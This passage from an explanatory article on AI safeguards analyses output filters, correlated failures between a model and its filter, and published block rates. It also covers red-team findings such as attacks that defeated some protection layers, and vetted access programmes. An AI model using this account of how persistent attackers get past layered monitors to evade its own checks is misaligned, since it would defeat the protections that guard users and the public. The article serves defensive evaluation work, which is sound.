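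### Filters as a second barrier

An output filter checks an answer before the user receives it. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate monitors for requests and answers are now standard on the most advanced models, though monitors that read text can add considerable delay and computation. If a model leaks in one answer out of 1,000 and the filter misses one leak in 100, users will see a leak in one answer out of 100,000, which meets the target for 1,000 attempts.

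But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the filter misses one in 100 of the leaks this model produces. Suppose the developer tested the filter on sentences that name Truro. Training has made the model avoid the name, so most of its remaining leaks are indirect, such as "Cornwall's only city", and the filter misses half of all its leaks. Users then see a leak in one answer out of 2,000, and someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance, rather than a 1% chance, of getting one.

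The model leaking a fact and the filter missing it are close to independent when they have unrelated causes, such as an unlucky random draw in the model and an unrelated flaw in the filter. They are not independent if the developer trained the model and the filter on the same incomplete list of facts, because both will tend to miss whatever the list omits. They are also not independent when a user learns from each failed attempt, since that user is searching for answers that get past both.

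For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its filters "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, but the company doesn't say how much this reduced the correlation. Tests of ChatGPT agent gave mixed evidence. OpenAI reports that FAR.AI, an outside testing organisation, found three weaknesses that defeated some but not all layers of protection. FAR.AI also warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could be a single point of failure. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them.

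A developer can measure the dependence by testing the filter on the model's own leaks. To support a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the filter has to catch 299 leaks without missing any. If the model leaks once in 1,000 answers, collecting that many leaks takes about 299,000 answers, nearly the same number needed to test the model and filter together. The filter reduces the risk, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers needed for plain sampling unless the developer assumes independence.

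### What the laboratories measured

Published results are far from a leak rate of 1 in 100,000, although most come from deliberately difficult tests. Dataconomy's *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (2025) gives an early figure for a monitor on o3 and o4-mini. The Astra figures are from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation.

| System | Test | Harmful requests or answers stopped | Effect on harmless use |
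|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Simulated risky prompts | 98.7% | – |
| Claude's filters, 2025 | 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% | – |
| ChatGPT agent's second filter, 2025 | Hard cases in biology | 83.8% | 35.3% of flags were wrong |
| GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards, 2026 | SecureBio's biology requests | 82.9% | 4.7% of harmless requests refused |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems. Dataconomy notes that OpenAI admitted the 98.7% figure doesn't account for people who try new prompts after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 73% of the time. By September 2026, OpenAI had a test that accounts for persistence, which a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra, without filters, did better on this test than earlier models.

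ChatGPT agent's results show that several good barriers together can still let harmful answers through. OpenAI reports that, with training as its only safeguard, the model answered 87.9% of the hardest prompts safely. A first filter recognised 96.0% of biology content and passed it to a second, which caught 83.8% of the harmful material in its own test. If all these failures were independent, about 2.4% of answers to such prompts would be harmful and get through. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 91% chance of at least one success. Ordinary requests would succeed far less often, but the developer is concerned about people who choose their prompts carefully.

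Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But they also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it expects the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people who defend computer systems.

A developer can repair a filter much faster than it can retrain a model. Anthropic trained a filter on variations of the attacks in the earlier half of its data, which cut the success rate of the later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although deployment could take days. False alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A quick repair can stop an attacker from getting answers they still need, but it can't take back information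 that has already leaked, such as an address.

### Keeping knowledge for vetted users

The best argument for leaving some information in a model is that certain people should have it. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved security specialists fuller use of its models. OpenAI tested its model Astra on requests to demonstrate that a software flaw is exploitable, which defenders do to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. With that access, it still fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks.

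Vetting creates new ways for an attacker to gain access, such as passing the checks or stealing an approved customer's access key. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its filters. It monitors their use, watches for leaked keys and sets security requirements. It considers this kind of misuse unlikely but gives no failure rate. The risk may be worth taking for vaccine research or computer security, but keeping the Truro woman's address in the weights has no benefit that would justify it, because no group of approved users needs to get her address from a chatbot.
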